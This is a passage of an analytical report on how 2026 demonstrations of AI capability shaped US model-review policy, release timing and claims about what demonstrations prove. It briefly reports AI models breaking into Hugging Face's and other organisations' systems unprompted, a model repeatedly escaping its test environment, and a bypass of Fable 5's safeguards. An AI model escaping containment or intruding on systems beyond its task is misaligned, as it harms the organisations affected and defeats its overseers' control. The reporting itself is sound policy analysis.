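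By early May, Axios was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. This made it hard to dismiss the capability as a publicity trick, but it also weakened the case for treating Mythos as exceptional. Clark had told a conference in April that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar ones within months. OpenAI then limited a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected defenders, according to Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written news. OpenAI may have shared Anthropic's fears or seen how well the restricted launch had worked.

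The evidence suggests that the advance was real and large, but that Anthropic's lead was somewhat exaggerated. The anonymous participant's doubts about what models could do on command also soon looked outdated. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, without being told to.

### A phone call takes Fable off the market

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June, Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed sensitive requests to a weaker model. US officials had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to postpone the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

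Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with the White House about something else. Officials suggested that he tell Bessent, and he did that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs these events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved.

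The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

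Anthropic thought the decision was a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and open process set out in law. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

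Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that models like this could do severe damage in the wrong hands. On 12 June it had to convince them within hours that one gap in its safeguards didn't matter much. These claims can both be true, since the gap gave access to only a small part of the model's capabilities. But officials who had taken the warning seriously had reason to be cautious about the second claim. Uren advised Anthropic to stop talking about how dangerous its models were and to agree when the government asked it to review its safeguards.

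Officials had other grievances. According to The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that about 50 more had been added. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Jassy's call may therefore have settled an argument already under way.

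The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had lost almost three weeks of sales of its best public model, starting less than two weeks after it filed confidentially to sell its shares.

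### OpenAI shows its next two models

OpenAI took a more cooperative approach, previewing GPT-5.6 for the White House before release, and still faced restrictions. In late June, two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. If the source is right, OpenAI would have had an easier launch with a less capable model.

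OpenAI agreed to the delay, but its launch announcement said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. The company presented the delay as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The Commerce Department approved that release after further tests (Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*), and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

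OpenAI launched publicly 13 days after its limited launch and avoided the embarrassment of withdrawing a product that people were already using. Cooperation probably helped, and OpenAI was also on better terms with the president. At the G7 summit in France that month, Altman sat beside Trump, while Amodei was across the room.

Altman went back to Washington at the end of July to brief officials on another unreleased model, apparently the one OpenAI later named Astra. He planned to meet Bessent, Lutnick and members of Congress, according to Semafor. The Next Web's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026) reports that he would push for quick approval. His main example was the model's disproof in May of a 1946 conjecture in geometry. He also intended to promote teams of AI agents that handle complex business tasks together. OpenAI announced further mathematical results on 1 August,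 the deadline for the government's review process.

Both outlets wrote before the meetings, so they describe what Altman planned to show. No detailed account of the sessions is public. The Next Web also attributed the Hugging Face break-in to this model and reported that OpenAI had earlier paused the model because it repeatedly escaped its test environment. An official could reasonably have seen these abilities as a reason to approve the model sooner or to examine it longer.

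There is little sign that Altman got the speed he wanted. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that by early September the administration had reviewed Astra, but OpenAI hadn't released it. Altman called the review a "productive process". Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capability, and the company's own rules required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI's precautions may therefore have delayed the release as much as the government did.

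### Rules that only the participants can read

The companies helped write the review process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all commented on a draft, and on 4 August they and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent people to Washington to go over it. The White House decided not to publish the result. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) was among the first reports of that decision.

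Under the June order, taking part is voluntary, the government can have a model for up to 30 days, and nobody needs a licence. The details that matter most to an outsider are secret, including how capable a model must be to qualify and what happens when officials and a company disagree about the risk. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called it "baffling" to have secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Keeping the cyber tests secret is easy to defend, since a published list would help companies prepare for them and show attackers what worries the government, but those reasons would not justify hiding the procedure.

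The word "voluntary" also overstates companies' freedom to refuse. In June, Anthropic had turned down a request to delay a model and then had to withdraw the model within days. Any company that later received a similar request would remember that. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy" without clear rules.

This arrangement has advantages for the largest companies. They have regular contact with the officials who examine their models, and they know the rules, while smaller competitors may not. Critics have long suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of supporting regulation to gain this kind of advantage. But neither company got what it had asked for. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in July that the company still wanted a national standard passed by Congress, and Anthropic wanted an open process set out in law.

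### What else was pushing officials?

In February, before Mythos appeared, a hacker used Claude to help steal millions of Mexican tax and voting records, according to Bloomberg. Amazon disclosed that month that a group of Russian hackers had used AI to get past more than 600 firewalls. Neither case led the White House to consider reviewing new models, but both would have made Anthropic's warning easier to believe.

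Competition is another possible explanation. Once OpenAI had a model as good as Mythos, and Chinese companies were not far behind, officials could no longer handle the problem through an arrangement with one company. They might have reached the same conclusion a month or two later even if Anthropic had never briefed them. Yet GPT-5.5, which Axios rated just as capable as Mythos, was on public sale by June and caused far less alarm. This suggests that Anthropic's warning and its decision to withhold the model affected officials more than the capability alone would have.

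The Hugging Face break-in came too late to explain the June order, but it had a clearer effect in Congress. In the month of the break-in, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems three times. In December, House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies over such incidents, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The demonstration staged for Garbarino's committee is not known to have prompted a bill, whereas the break-in, which was an accident, prompted one within weeks.

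Personal relationships affected the details of almost every decision. Friends of the president got the first order stopped, and Jassy spoke with Bessent a day before the export controls. But these relationships were not why the government first became interested in reviewing models. Hassett and other officials named Mythos as the reason for acting in April, and the White House was drafting its plans within a month. The previews most likely led the government to act on a general worry, and to do so sooner. People with access to Trump then determined how strict the policy would be.

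### Telling the government first

At the G20 meeting in September, Altman told Axios that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon, and he asked the public to "take our word for it". Anthropic and OpenAI asked for similar trust on 5 December, in a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

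The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

The government had acted before most people knew about the discovery. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to the news site The Record. It also saw no immediate threat. There was no public demonstration, and officials could have their own specialists examine the mathematics instead of judging by how impressed they felt.

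Everyone else, including investors, had no way to assess the discovery and had to rely on those specialists and the companies. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price fell sharply as investors reacted to them.

As in June, officials who believed the companies also wanted to restrain them. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because nobody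 can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

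## Are releases timed for political and financial effect?

On 1 August 2026, the deadline for the US government's new process for reviewing AI models, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from the model Altman had been describing to officials that week. Many other AI announcements have coincided with similar events. The timing was probably planned in some cases, but a company can have several reasons for choosing a date, and each reason would leave different evidence.

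| Motive | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To come before a rival | Messages about the rival's plans, or a date moved forward on news of them | The company set the date before it heard about the rival |
| To coincide with a political decision | Emails linking the launch to a vote, an order or a meeting | The decision moved and the launch did not |
| To precede fundraising | Investor documents that mention the launch, or a launch brought forward to beat a closing date | Investors agreed the terms before they saw the system |
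| Readiness | Tests and safety reports finished just before the launch | The system sat finished for weeks |

Companies rarely publish documents showing why they chose a release date, so most claims about timing rely on how close the release was to a political or financial event. A date can also have more than one motive, as when a company finishes a model and then holds it for a week to suit a minister's visit. The company also decides how much testing is enough, so it partly chooses when a model is ready.

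### How often would the dates match by chance?

Suppose a company makes 30 notable announcements a year, counting models, products and research results, and that it picks the days at random. It then makes about 0.58 announcements in an average week, and the chance of at least one in any given week is

1 − e^(−30 × 7/365) ≈ 44%

The chance that the company announces something in the week of a given summit or vote by coincidence is therefore a little under one half. If a critic checks five such weeks, the chance of finding at least one announcement is about 94%.

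A match is still weak evidence of planning. If a company that planned its launch around a vote were certain to hit the right week, a match would be about 2.3 times as likely with planning as without it. Someone who initially put the chance of planning at 20% should then raise it to about 36%.

A match on the exact day is much stronger evidence, because the chance of one by coincidence is only 8%. It would raise the same person's suspicion to about 76%. But this estimate holds only if the critic picked the political event before looking at the launch date. If the critic would also have counted a court ruling, a trade deal or a speech, a coincidental match is much more likely.

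The problem of coincidence is worse for the industry as a whole. Borri and colleagues list 65 model releases over roughly two years. If 20 days a year count as politically important, three or four of those releases would fall on one by chance, and journalists would probably write about them. Accidental matches are more common than this estimate, which assumes random launch dates, because companies and governments both avoid weekends and holidays.

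### DeepSeek and inauguration day

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company owned by a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on important tests, and anyone could download it. The same day, Donald Trump became US president, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting in Beijing where China's premier, Li Qiang, heard opinions on the government's annual work report.

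American stock markets were closed on 20 January for a public holiday, and Nvidia's shares rose over the next two days. By the following weekend DeepSeek's app was overtaking ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia fell 17% and lost about $589 billion in value, a record one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if good models were this cheap to train. DeepSeek had reported a month earlier that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million.

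Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Texas banned the app from state government devices within days, and members of Congress proposed a similar federal ban. Leaders of the House committee on China asked for tighter controls on chips. In April, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules on sales to China. Officials had been considering such controls before R1, so the release probably strengthened an existing case for them.

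China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They then invited leading AI developers to high-level party meetings and encouraged local governments to use more AI in critical infrastructure. If the surprise was genuine, the leaders probably did not plan the release.

No document or participant has linked the date to the inauguration, and a company that wanted American attention would be unlikely to choose a day when Trump's return filled the news. The meeting with the premier is a more plausible reason, since a founder would like to arrive with a recent success. But DeepSeek may also simply have wanted to finish before the Lunar New Year holiday, which was about to begin, as Chinese companies like to do before their staff go home. Moonshot, one of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, announced a reasoning model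 on the same day.

By 2026, Chinese developers were releasing many models around Lunar New Year, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on 16 February, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper treats these releases as imitation of DeepSeek, so they can't show that the holiday determined R1's date. DeepSeek may simply have released R1 when it was ready, since it had shown a preview in November 2024 and released the underlying model that December.

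Bill Ackman, an American investor, wondered publicly whether DeepSeek's parent fund had bet against Nvidia. No trading records have surfaced to support this. The fund would have had to foresee that investors who had ignored DeepSeek's cost figure for a month would panic a week after the release.

There is better evidence that R1 changed its competitors' schedules. When Nvidia's shares fell, Altman praised the model on social media and wrote that "we will pull up some releases." He did not say which, but OpenAI released Deep Research less than a week later. Altman could have been presenting existing plans as a response to R1, but his statement is still stronger evidence about timing than a matching date.

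### An Olympiad medal on closing day

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI judged that the model had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI made the announcement on the day of the closing ceremony, although the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until a week after it so that the students would get the attention.

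Google DeepMind received the same score from the Olympiad's official graders and announced it two days after OpenAI, with the organisers' permission. Harmonic, a smaller company, waited until 28 July. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the one organiser he had contacted asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it did. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI had not been working with the organisers, so it may not have received the request to wait longer.

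Even if Brown is right, he explained only why OpenAI thought it was allowed to announce that day, not why it hurried. OpenAI could expect other companies to have results on the same six problems within days. By going first, it had two days as the only company with a gold-medal result. Fear of being second is the most likely explanation, although nobody at OpenAI has said so publicly. It would explain the timing without any political or financial event.

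### Ten results after a week in Washington

Altman's meetings with the administration in late July 2026 were mainly about Astra, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. That Saturday, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and credited an internal version of Astra. The results included tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which settled a central question in the branch of algebra that studies symmetry. OpenAI said the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, cost roughly $2,000. It also published proofs that a computer could check.

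The case for political timing is stronger here than for R1. OpenAI had some control over the meetings and the announcement, both concerned the same model, and the government was about to settle how it would review such models. But a company with a powerful new model would naturally tell officials and the public about it at around the same time. The announcement also came after the meetings, so it could not have impressed officials beforehand, though Altman could have told them about the results in private.

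A rival's announcement may also have influenced the release date. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, noted that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that Claude had found cryptographic weaknesses. "Now it's OpenAI's turn to flex," he wrote. The mathematical papers ran to almost 250 pages, so OpenAI had probably started on them before Anthropic's news, even if the news affected when it released them.

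Experts interviewed by Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, soon disputed OpenAI's initial claim that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he and a colleague had published in 2016 and did not credit them. The proof about groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, thought OpenAI's own mathematicians had tried to give proper credit and blamed "the big PR machine". OpenAI later corrected its wording. A rushed launch could produce such mistakes, but so could careless publicity without any time pressure.

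### The race over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that this breakdown can happen, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth.

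Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying closely related problems in what Buckmaster called a personal collaboration. They used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The sequence of events is based on accounts from both sides.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction |
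| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's system finds a proof for Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | A computer check of the proof finishes, and OpenAI researchers speak to Buckmaster |
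| 7 September, just before midnight | Buckmaster announces the results he obtained with Alpöge |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof about 12 hours later |

Altman wrote that OpenAI started on the Navier–Stokes problem because there had been rumours about Anthropic's models and "we were curious if ours could do it too", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents on the problem and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It did not intend to claim the prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the release as a showcase, meant to inform the world about the pace of progress and what to expect from upcoming models.

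Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had learned which direction to take from his work with Alpöge. Their approach used "forcing", an outside force acting on the fluid, and he alleged that OpenAI concentrated on this after hearing about their progress, according to Scientific American. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he raised the possibility that this private material had contributed to OpenAI's work. He also said that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

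Bubeck denied asking for Alpöge's name to be removed from Alpöge's own work. He said they were discussing whether Buckmaster could lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he had remarked it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", and said he had withdrawn it immediately. Altman said his team had acted with integrity.

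OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to train its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also pointed out that the two proofs for the Euler equations covered different cases, since its own involved no outside force, and it credited the pair with proving the version with an outside force first.

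No independent party has examined the private conversations or the data. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both groups drew on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity of their approaches is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet and might have found that work themselves. The company could help settle the question by releasing the agents' logs.

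The rumours clearly explain why OpenAI started on 1 September, but only partly explain when it announced the result. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and to recognise their priority, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. A company that cared only about being first would not have offered that. Still, OpenAI announced the result only two days after the computer check and briefed reporters before publishing the proof, according to The Next Web.

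Fear of being second had a clearer effect on when the two mathematicians announced their work, as they had no product to launch or shares to sell. They had planned to spend longer making their proofs readable, but brought the announcement forward after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop".

OpenAI could not have known on 1 September when its agents would find a proof, or whether they would find one at all. Without Altman's admission, though, outsiders might have settled on a political or financial explanation for the timing. Axios reported that he had appeared on stage with Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at the G20 meeting on 2 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week as the proof, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), and it was seeking money from investors that month.

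### Is there ever a time without fundraising?

Large AI companies raise money so often that almost any launch comes shortly before a funding round. OpenAI spent much of 2026 raising money or preparing to list its shares. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in early June, Altman was meeting White House officials and members of Congress while OpenAI prepared for the listing. Those meetings also followed directly from the executive order on AI security that Trump signed that week.

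Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.8 in the week of its May funding round looks more suggestive of deliberate timing. But large investors normally agree a price before a deal is announced, so the launch could have influenced them only if they had already seen the model privately. A reasonable guess is that it was more useful for impressing the wider market before Anthropic filed for its own listing a few days later, but no public document shows that fundraising determined the date.

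### Why fear of being second brings releases forward

Economists use the term preemption game for a contest in which each side would like to wait but may lose out if the other moves first. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper, applies the idea to two AI companies. Each company's model improves with time, but by less and less, and a better model does less harm to society. The first company to release gets more than half of the market and keeps that share. A company that releases at time *t* earns

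profit = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × market share

Here *q(t)* is the quality the model has reached, *v* is what customers would pay for that quality, and *r* is the rate at which delay reduces the value of profit. A company with no rival would wait until further improvement no longer made up for the delay. If two companies compete, each can gain by releasing just before the other, which moves the first release earlier until going first is worth no more than going second.

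In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market. A company with no rival would release at time 2.40, close to the best time for society, 2.64. With a rival, it releases at 0.38, when the model's quality is about 0.32 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, instead of the 0.91 it would reach without a rival. The figures depend on the numbers Qi chose, but in the model a larger reward for being first always leads to an earlier release.

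Qi also concludes that both companies will release at the same time, and cites November 2025, when OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released models between the 12th and the 24th. This conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's formula. If one company releases at 0.38, the other would earn about 0.15 by releasing then too, but about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and accepting 30% of the market. The formula therefore predicts that one company will release early and the other much later.

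The November 2025 cluster may be less remarkable than it looks. If the industry releases 30 comparable models a year at random times, the chance of four or more in a particular 13-day period is about 2%. But a year has 28 such periods, so the chance that at least one contains such a cluster is about even. With 15 releases a year, the chance of a cluster somewhere in the year drops to about 6%. Whether the cluster needs a special explanation therefore depends on which models are counted as comparable.

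Direct evidence of racing is more convincing. Qi cites the "Code Red" that Altman declared inside OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. OpenAI moved people and resources away from planned products to respond faster.

Scientists behave in a similar way. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied researchers competing to work out the shapes of proteins, where a public database records objective measures of each result's quality. The most promising projects attracted more competition, finished sooner and produced lower-quality results. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Those who came second received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). This disadvantage helps to explain why Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried even though they apologised for the quality of their papers.

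Government reviews could make the rush worse. In Qi's model, if a company has to freeze its AI system during a compulsory waiting period, it submits an earlier and worse version to keep its place in line. This doesn't happen if the company can keep improving the system while it waits. The detailed rules of the American process are secret, so outsiders can't tell which case applies there.

### When waiting makes the news look better

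A company without a close rival may have a reason to hold back. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a company that may learn up to two pieces of news about its own value over two periods. It can disclose either, both or neither. Whatever it discloses must be true, and it cannot prove that it has no other news. It wants a high share price in both periods, and investors set the price at what they think the company is worth.

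Guttman and colleagues proved that if the company discloses only one piece of news, its final share price is at least as high when that news comes out late as when it comes out early. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since early disclosure could seem like a sign that the company had nothing to hide.

Investors are trying to guess whether the company is hiding a second piece of news. Suppose they see four equally likely possibilities. In two of them there is no second piece, and investors estimate that it would be worth 50. In the third the company is hiding news worth 10, and in the fourth it is hiding news worth 30. The average is 35. If the company disclosed nothing at first, investors can rule out the fourth possibility, because the company would have published news worth 30 at that stage. The average of the other three is about 37. Guttman and colleagues show in the 2011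 draft of the paper that this always works in the company's favour, because the possibilities that investors rule out are worse than the average.

The theory fits AI companies only partly. It assumes that investors can trust whatever the company discloses, and it leaves out competitors who might publish first. It also doesn't cover choosing a date to coincide with a vote or a summit. It does explain why a company might withhold an early success while waiting for a better one, though the reason to wait weakens as rivals catch up.

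Publishing a research result lets a company avoid part of this choice. Qi suggests that a developer with a strong model can demonstrate its capability by announcing a result while still working on the product. OpenAI announced both the August results and the Navier–Stokes proof before customers could use the models behind them.

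## What does a demonstration prove about capability?

Mathematicians could check the proofs that OpenAI published in August and September 2026, but they had to judge the unreleased models behind those proofs from work that OpenAI had chosen to show. The audience of any demonstration similarly sees a success and has to guess what else the system can do.

The audience's guess about capability can be wrong in several ways, even if the presenter says nothing false. The presenter may have tried many times and shown only what worked. Staging can make the conditions look harder than they were. People may have helped the system, or the run may have cost far more than any customer would pay. Even an honest, cheap and unaided success may not generalise, because the task may have less in common with other tasks than the audience assumes.

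### Counting the failures

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A system that succeeds only 5% of the time will therefore produce at least one success in 50 tries with probability 92%.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
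| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A successful demonstration is very weak evidence of reliability unless the audience knows how many attempts were made. Suppose an investor thinks a system is equally likely to be good, succeeding 90% of the time, or poor, succeeding 5% of the time. If the presenter names the task in advance and gets one try, a success should raise the investor's confidence that the system is good from 50% to 95%. If the presenter made 50 tries in private and shows the best one, confidence should rise only to 52%, because even a poor system would nearly always succeed at least once in 50 tries.

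OpenAI called its August results "a selection of ten results". Willison noticed that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 each on without solving them. An account on the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results. If the rumour is true and the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI would have spent about $100,000 for each published result.

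A 2% success rate would still be very useful in mathematics, because a theorem needs only one proof. If a computer can check the proofs, failed attempts cost money but do no other harm. A self-driving car with the same success rate would be useless, because it would need help on 49 of every 50 journeys.

### Tesla's drive to the office

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of one of its cars driving on streets and a highway in California, then parking. In an opening caption, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. The company had just started selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" for $3,000.

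In January 2023, Reuters reported testimony about Tesla's 2016 video from Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the company's driver-assistance software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Tesla had chosen the route and mapped it in three dimensions beforehand. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and a car had hit a fence in the company's car park while engineers were trying to get it to park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could get in 2016.

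California requires companies to report how often a person takes over from a self-driving test car. Tesla reported 182 takeovers in 550 miles that autumn, or about one every three miles. If takeovers came at random, a car would complete a ten-mile drive without one only about 4% of the time, but 50 attempts would give an 84% chance of at least one clean run. This calculation is only an illustration, since the prepared route was probably easier than Tesla's average test mile, but it shows that a system that needed constant supervision could still produce a flawless video.

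### Gemini's conversation

Google announced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video. The model seemed to watch a man's hands and talk with him as he drew a duck, moved cups and played rock, paper, scissors. Google wrote in a note under the video that it had shortened the delays and the model's answers.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, reported a day later that the conversation had not happened as shown. Google told her that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed their questions. In the video, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors after seeing the three gestures one after another. According to Google's own post for developers, the staff had shown the model all three gestures together and added a hint that this was a game.

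Gemini could recognise the game from pictures, which was impressive in 2023. The staging exaggerated its speed, hid the hint and made it look as if Gemini could follow live video and speech. Alphabet's shares rose about 5% the day after the launch, but investors had also seen Gemini's benchmark scores by then, so the rise can't be attributed to the video alone.

In December 2024, a year after the staged conversation, Google and OpenAI both released assistants that could talk with people about live video. Tesla took far longer. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, about nine years after its demonstration, and still put an employee in every car. Both videos showed an intended product, and viewers could not tell from them how long the real one would take.

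### Which o3?

OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and released a model of that name in April 2025. Until that release, the test scores reported in December were the best public evidence of what o3 could do.

| Test | Announced in December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles | 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times the computing power | 41% at the low setting, 53% at the medium setting |
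| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 25.2% | about 10% |

An independent body, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran the puzzle tests in both months. Its December figures were correct for the system it tested, but OpenAI later confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and used less computing power. For the 87.5% score, the December system generated 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. It had to choose its answers without being told which attempts were right, so the score wasn't cherry-picked. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the foundation thought the run might have cost as much as $30,000 a puzzle. The foundation had estimated that a person would do one for about $5.

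Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, tested the released model on the mathematics problems and got a lower score than OpenAI had reported. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up around the model or a different selection of problems. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's own chart in December had included a lower score close to Epoch's, though most people remembered the higher figure of 25%. FrontierMath's independence was also in question, because OpenAI had paid for it and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems had not known this.

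The announcement was a good guide for investors to what models would soon do, but not to what the next product would do at a normal price.

### Ten solutions that were already in the library

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps a website that lists which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who had demonstrated Deep Research in Washington that January, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others.

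He deleted the post after mathematicians objected. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His website listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, which did not mean that none existed.

GPT-5 had done something useful. The papers were obscure enough for a specialist to have missed them, and Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, pointed out how hard it is to search the literature. The mistake was to confuse finding old papers with proving new theorems. Someone who is very good at the first may be no good at the second, so an investor can infer little about a model's ability to prove theorems from its ability to find papers.

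Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model did solve an important open Erdős problem, the 1946 conjecture in geometry that Altman planned to present to officials that summer. Anyone who had dismissed the whole idea as hype in October 2025 would have been wrong by May. But even real solutions to Erdős problems may be a poor guide to how AI will perform in the rest of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that mathematicians are studying what makes these problems unusual to work out how far AI's success with them will carry over.

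### Persuading an official who isn't fooled

In all these cases, the audience lacked some fact about the demonstration. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even a careful official who knew all the facts would not necessarily be safe. Its example has a prosecutor persuading a judge, but the same numbers apply to a company persuading an official.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a new system is transformative rather than ordinary. The official will act, say by signing a large contract, only if that probability reaches 0.5, so without a demonstration the official does nothing. The company wants the official to act whether or not the system is transformative.

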